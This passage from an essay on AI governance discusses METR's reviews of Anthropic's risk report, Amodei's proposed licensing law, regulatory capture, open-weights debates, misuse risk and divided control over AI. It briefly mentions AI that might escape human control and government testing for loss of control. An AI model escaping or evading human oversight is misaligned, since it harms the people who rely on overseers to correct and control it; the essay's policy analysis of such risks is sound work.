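The reviews still made a difference. According to Brinsa, Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The company was less certain in a private version of the report, and METR calculated from that version's figures that one important indicator implied a 1.97-fold speedup. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report alone could not have known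 that the figure was so close to double.

In an earlier review, METR (2026) found a plainer mistake. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and METR expected the company to revise its report. METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low but thought its evidence was inadequate, which suggests that METR wasn't only trying to please the company.

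SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR published its most critical findings after the essay came out in September, and they count against the suspicion that friendship would keep the reviewers quiet. They don't answer the complaint about authority, because METR could see a great deal and embarrass the company but couldn't delay a model or compel anyone to give it a document.

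Legislators have found it hard to get the redacted information. On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee on business and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026) replied for the company a week later, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that it couldn't give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

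Anthropic may be right that publishing everything would speed up its rivals, which could make the race more dangerous. But the committee could have read the evidence in private. Anthropic now decides how much of the evidence anyone else can see, even though it is the company under review. A judge or regulator with the right to see the full report could instead decide which parts to keep secret, and rivals would learn no more than they do now.

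## Does moving the power to governments, or spreading it widely, reduce the danger?

A regulator who can read a company's secrets can also leak them, and one who can shut the company down can threaten to do it. Suppose a health inspector can close the café. If he closes it because of rats, the customers are safer. But he could also hint to the manager that a free lunch would help her pass, or close the café because she put up a poster for a candidate he opposes. If nobody can overrule him, his power is worrying for the same reason hers was.

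Anyone who distrusts technology leaders because nobody can check them also has to ask who could check their overseers. The main alternatives are to give a government final say over AI, or to spread AI so widely that nobody has final say.

### A public power to say no

Amodei made a detailed case for public authority on 30 November 2026, in the essay that announced Anthropic's 14-day wait. Amodei calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes a law that would slow companies down without stopping them. Parekh describes most of its parts:

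- Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. The government could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees, much as bank examiners do.
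- Companies would wait before using a new model to help build the next. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, put the wait at 60 to 90 days.
- A qualified agency would hold back any model that reached a set level of capability without safety and security to match.

The rules on internal use matter because a leader might abuse his power with a model he never sells. Parekh thinks the powers to block training come close to requiring a licence to train, since an agency could stop a model that posed no immediate danger. No official can stop such a model under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

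A law could also slow every American company at once, which no company can do alone. Amodei argues that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

His plan also includes some protection against officials. He wants a defined procedure for blocking a model because he fears arbitrary and secretive decisions. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could be stricter. Companies that obeyed the law could still face lawsuits.

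Anthropic has its own reasons to care about procedure. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that the US government pulled the company's Fable 5 model in June 2026. The company recovered, and a later version is now on general sale, but the government had shown that it could take a frontier model off the market before Congress had passed a law like the one Amodei wants. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, criticise the wider habit of governing technology with laws that Congress wrote for other purposes and industries, and they call for a new expert agency. A law written for AI could specify when officials may stop a model and who hears the appeal, whereas an official who stretches an old law can more easily improvise the procedure.

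An agency with only a veto is less dangerous because it can't order a company to build anything. But if the company badly needs approval, the agency can use its veto to make demands. An official might let a company know that its model would pass sooner if it stopped criticising the president. This would be harder if the agency had to publish its reasons and defend them in court, because the official would need a plausible safety objection to justify the delay.

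Other critics think Amodei is asking for far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible choice is to stop the car. He supposes, optimistically, that once AI is improving itself there might be six more generations of Claude before the critical point. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six under the proposed law would add 360 to 540. The extra time is useful only if somebody finds the problems and has the authority to act on them.

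### Would the companies capture the regulator?

David Sacks, the Trump adviser who told Anthropic and OpenAI to simply agree not to build superintelligence, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that a regulator has come to serve the companies it should restrain. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks objects that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules and small companies can't. If compliance cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company with revenue of $20 billion, but 40 per cent at a start-up with revenue of $50 million.

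Congress could exempt small companies, but it would have to decide which models count as frontier. In October Sacks attacked a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for setting the threshold at 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more companies every year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as accepting that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". So Sacks and Amodei disagree partly about where to set a threshold that both might accept.

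Small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove the safeguards. A rule based on what a model can do, as Amodei now prefers, would cover dangerous small models and exempt harmless ones. But somebody has to test a model to find out whether it is dangerous, and start-ups would again struggle to pay for the tests.

The charge of capture fits the waiting period less well. Anthropic's own version applies only to models that advance the frontier. If Congress copied that wording, the leading company would have to wait, but a company catching up would not. A leader who only wanted to hold back rivals would be unlikely to ask for this.

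Legislators can regulate AI without deciding whether Amodei is sincere. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks AI needs regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Congress could take a good idea from an interested party and write the details itself, if it had staff who understood the technology.

Whether Congress will do so is uncertain. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but President Trump would still have to sign a bill.

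### When a government and a company join forces

Regulation depends on the regulator and the company wanting different things. In the forecast of extreme power concentration discussed earlier, most of the risk came from routes involving a head of government, including one in which that leader allies with a leading AI company.

A power to license models would give the government and AI companies something to trade. Suppose a president wants an AI system that monitors his critics, and a chief executive wants the licensing agency to turn down her closest rival. Each can give the other what they want, though the public was counting on each to object to the other's plan. To outsiders, the deal might look like a safety agency rejecting a model on technical grounds.

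The Defense Department's retaliation against Anthropic shows how an honest company could come under pressure too. If the same administration could also have blocked Anthropic's next training run, refusing the department's terms would have been much more dangerous for the company. This is a reason to keep the agency that licenses models well separated from the officials who buy them.

A national agency also can't stop a foreign developer. Hassabis has endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on human control of AI. A pact that let governments inspect one another would spread power fairly widely. A single world authority would be harder to restrain, because nobody outside it could offer refuge or competition if it went wrong.

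### Altman's warning

In an interview with the podcaster David Senra on 23 August 2026, Altman argued that fear of AI can itself help a few people gain power (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). He said he worried that AI might escape human control, but also about people so frightened of this that they "feel a need to protect the world" and would trade away a lot of liberty for safety. He wanted society as a whole to decide where AI goes.

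Wheatley takes this as a dig at Amodei, but it applies to anyone who offers to be a guardian. If AI could destroy us, it seems natural to let only the most careful people control it. The greater the danger, the more power they can ask for, and the easier it becomes to treat anyone who objects as a danger too. Even guardians who sincerely believe this argument could leave everyone else with no say.

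Altman's point doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. A fire brigade can exaggerate the risk of fire to get a bigger budget, and the risk can still be real. Altman also has a stake in this, because regulators would restrain his company.

His proposals have since moved closer to Amodei's. In September he backed independent auditors and shared standards, according to Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. On 30 November he and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also praised competition because it "helps prevent a concentration of power".

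Parekh notes that they named no government role and no means of enforcement. Somebody would still have to decide when to raise the limit. If the leading companies decided this among themselves, a few people would set how capable everyone else's AI could be, which is close to what Altman warned about in August.

### Giving the models away

Some people would give the models to everyone to prevent control by a few. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, anyone with enough computing power can run and alter the model.

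On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that compares open models to the open-source software behind most of the internet. The number of signatories later reached 235, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories argue that closed models aren't inherently safe, because outsiders can breach or misuse them.

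Open weights do remove one kind of dependence. If the translator uses a chatbot in her work, its owner can raise the price, change its behaviour or close her account. If she instead downloads an open model and runs it on a rented server, she can keep using the version she likes even if its developer disapproves of her, and no government can quietly withdraw it.

Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, said that open source prevents power from concentrating. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), from the Chinese business news site Yicai, describes what the signatories stand to gain. Nvidia sells more chips if more developers run their own models. Meta's free models make it harder for rivals to charge high subscriptions. Anthropic and OpenAI, which did not sign at first, make their money from closed models. Commercial interest therefore explains much of each side's position, and we have to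 judge their arguments separately from it.

Anthropic still hadn't signed after OpenAI and Google did. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, denied ever wanting to ban open models and called them a public good if they lack dangerous capabilities. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, replied that the company just wanted to ban everything that made them good. Amodei mainly worries that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than anyone else and use it for conquest or repression. Publishing weights doesn't prevent this, because such a government, like a company, can keep its best model to itself.

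### Misuse by many hands

Spreading a dangerous capability replaces the risk that one powerful person will misuse it with the risk that any of the people who have it will. Suppose a model could help a user kill thousands of people, and each person with access has a one in 100,000 chance of using it that way in a given year. By the repeated-risk formula, the yearly chance of at least one attack is about 0.01 per cent if ten people have the model and about 10 per cent if 10,000 do. If a million people have it, an attack is nearly certain, even though almost all of them are harmless.

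These numbers are invented, and the argument has little force when the worst misuse is minor, such as a million people using a model to write spam. Its force also depends on whether the model helps attackers or defenders more. A bank can use an open model to find the holes in its software and fix them within days, but a city can't protect its residents from a new virus that quickly. Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist of the Chinese company AInnovation, told Yicai that defenders without equally capable open models would be helpless against hackers who use advanced AI. He added that if a closed model has a fatal flaw, outsiders can't even diagnose it.

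Publishing weights is also irreversible. A company can quickly withdraw a closed model, but nobody can get back every copy of published weights after thousands of people have downloaded them. This is a good reason to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing its weights, but not to restrict models that have none.

### Using a tool is not controlling it

Altman told Senra that AI is about to bring the greatest boom in small businesses anyone has seen. If he is right, millions of people will have more money and more choice about how to live. But a florist who runs her shop with ChatGPT has no say in what OpenAI trains next. If she can't easily switch to another company's model, she depends on OpenAI more with every task she gives ChatGPT.

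Open weights would give her more control than an app does, though less than their supporters sometimes suggest. She could alter the model she has, but she couldn't afford to train its successor, and the developer may not publish the next one. She would also need computing power, most of which belongs to a few large companies. Releasing a model's weights doesn't reduce Zuckerberg's voting power at Meta.

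Competition among open models would help her more than one company's generosity would. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which, according to 吕, matched leading closed American models on several tests at a fraction of the running cost. But leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so open weights widen access to the kind of AI people can already buy more than to the most advanced AI.

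### Better institutions and a seat for the public

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that people can reject the status quo without expecting superintelligence to remake society. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They urge institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

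Resilience means being able to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital that can run on paper records for a week is safer from a criminal with an open model, a careless company or a hostile government, and its managers don't have to guess which one will cause trouble. This makes resilience useful under any arrangement of power. It is less useful against a leader who gains control of the courts, because that leader would then control the institutions that should help people recover.

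How far to rely on this approach depends on how quickly AI's effects arrive. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. There may be time to reform agencies and train their staff if the effects arrive as gradually as Kapoor and his colleagues expect, but if they arrive much faster, a country will have to manage with the institutions it has.

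Better institutions could still leave ordinary people out. Some reformers want the public to have representatives in AI governance, such as a panel of citizens chosen by lot. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. This showed that the public can contribute to such decisions, but Anthropic chose the question and decided what to do with the answer, so it remained free to ignore the public.

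A panel would be a real check if it could delay a decision or force a regulator to respond to the panel in public. Its members would need help from experts who didn't work for the companies, and might still make mistakes. But the panel would give people like the translator some share in controlling the power they live under, which even a very competent agency can't do by itself.

### Four arrangements compared

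Under divided control, companies build AI, a public agency can block dangerous models, courts can overrule the agency, and legislators and the public have enough information to object. The table compares divided control with the alternatives.

| Arrangement | Who can abuse the power? | Who can stop them? | Can the mistake be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private control | A few founders and executives | Staff, customers, courts and governments, while the company still needs or fears them | Usually, unless the company gets far ahead |
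| State control | Heads of government and their officials | Courts, voters and legislators, if they stay independent | A mistaken ban can, but a seizure of power may last |
| Wide distribution | Anyone with the model and enough computing power | Police and defenders, often one attack at a time | Nobody can recall published weights |
| Divided control | A company and officials acting together, or an agency misusing its veto | Courts, legislators, rival companies and the public | Usually, while at least one of them can still refuse |

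Dividing power can reduce the danger. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a company's leader would use AI to seize control, and the same chance that the official in charge of regulating the company would. If either could do it alone, the chance that at least one of them would try is nearly 10 per cent. If each needs the other and their intentions are unrelated, the chance that both would try is only 0.25 per cent. But if a bad leader can find or recruit a willing official half the time, that chance rises to 2.5 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore depends on keeping the two sides independent.

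When more people can block projects, more useful ones are blocked too. If the company's board and the agency each independently reject one good project in ten by mistake, 19 per cent of good projects are blocked. Blocking a useful medical model could lead to deaths.

Requiring more agreement for decisions that nobody can reverse could limit this drawback. A company might need outside approval before publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but not before changing the tone of a chatbot. The agency's own powers could follow the same principle. Officials could stop a training run at once if they thought it was dangerous, but the order would lapse after 90 days unless a judge they hadn't appointed renewed it. Without a renewal, a wrongly accused company would lose at most three months.
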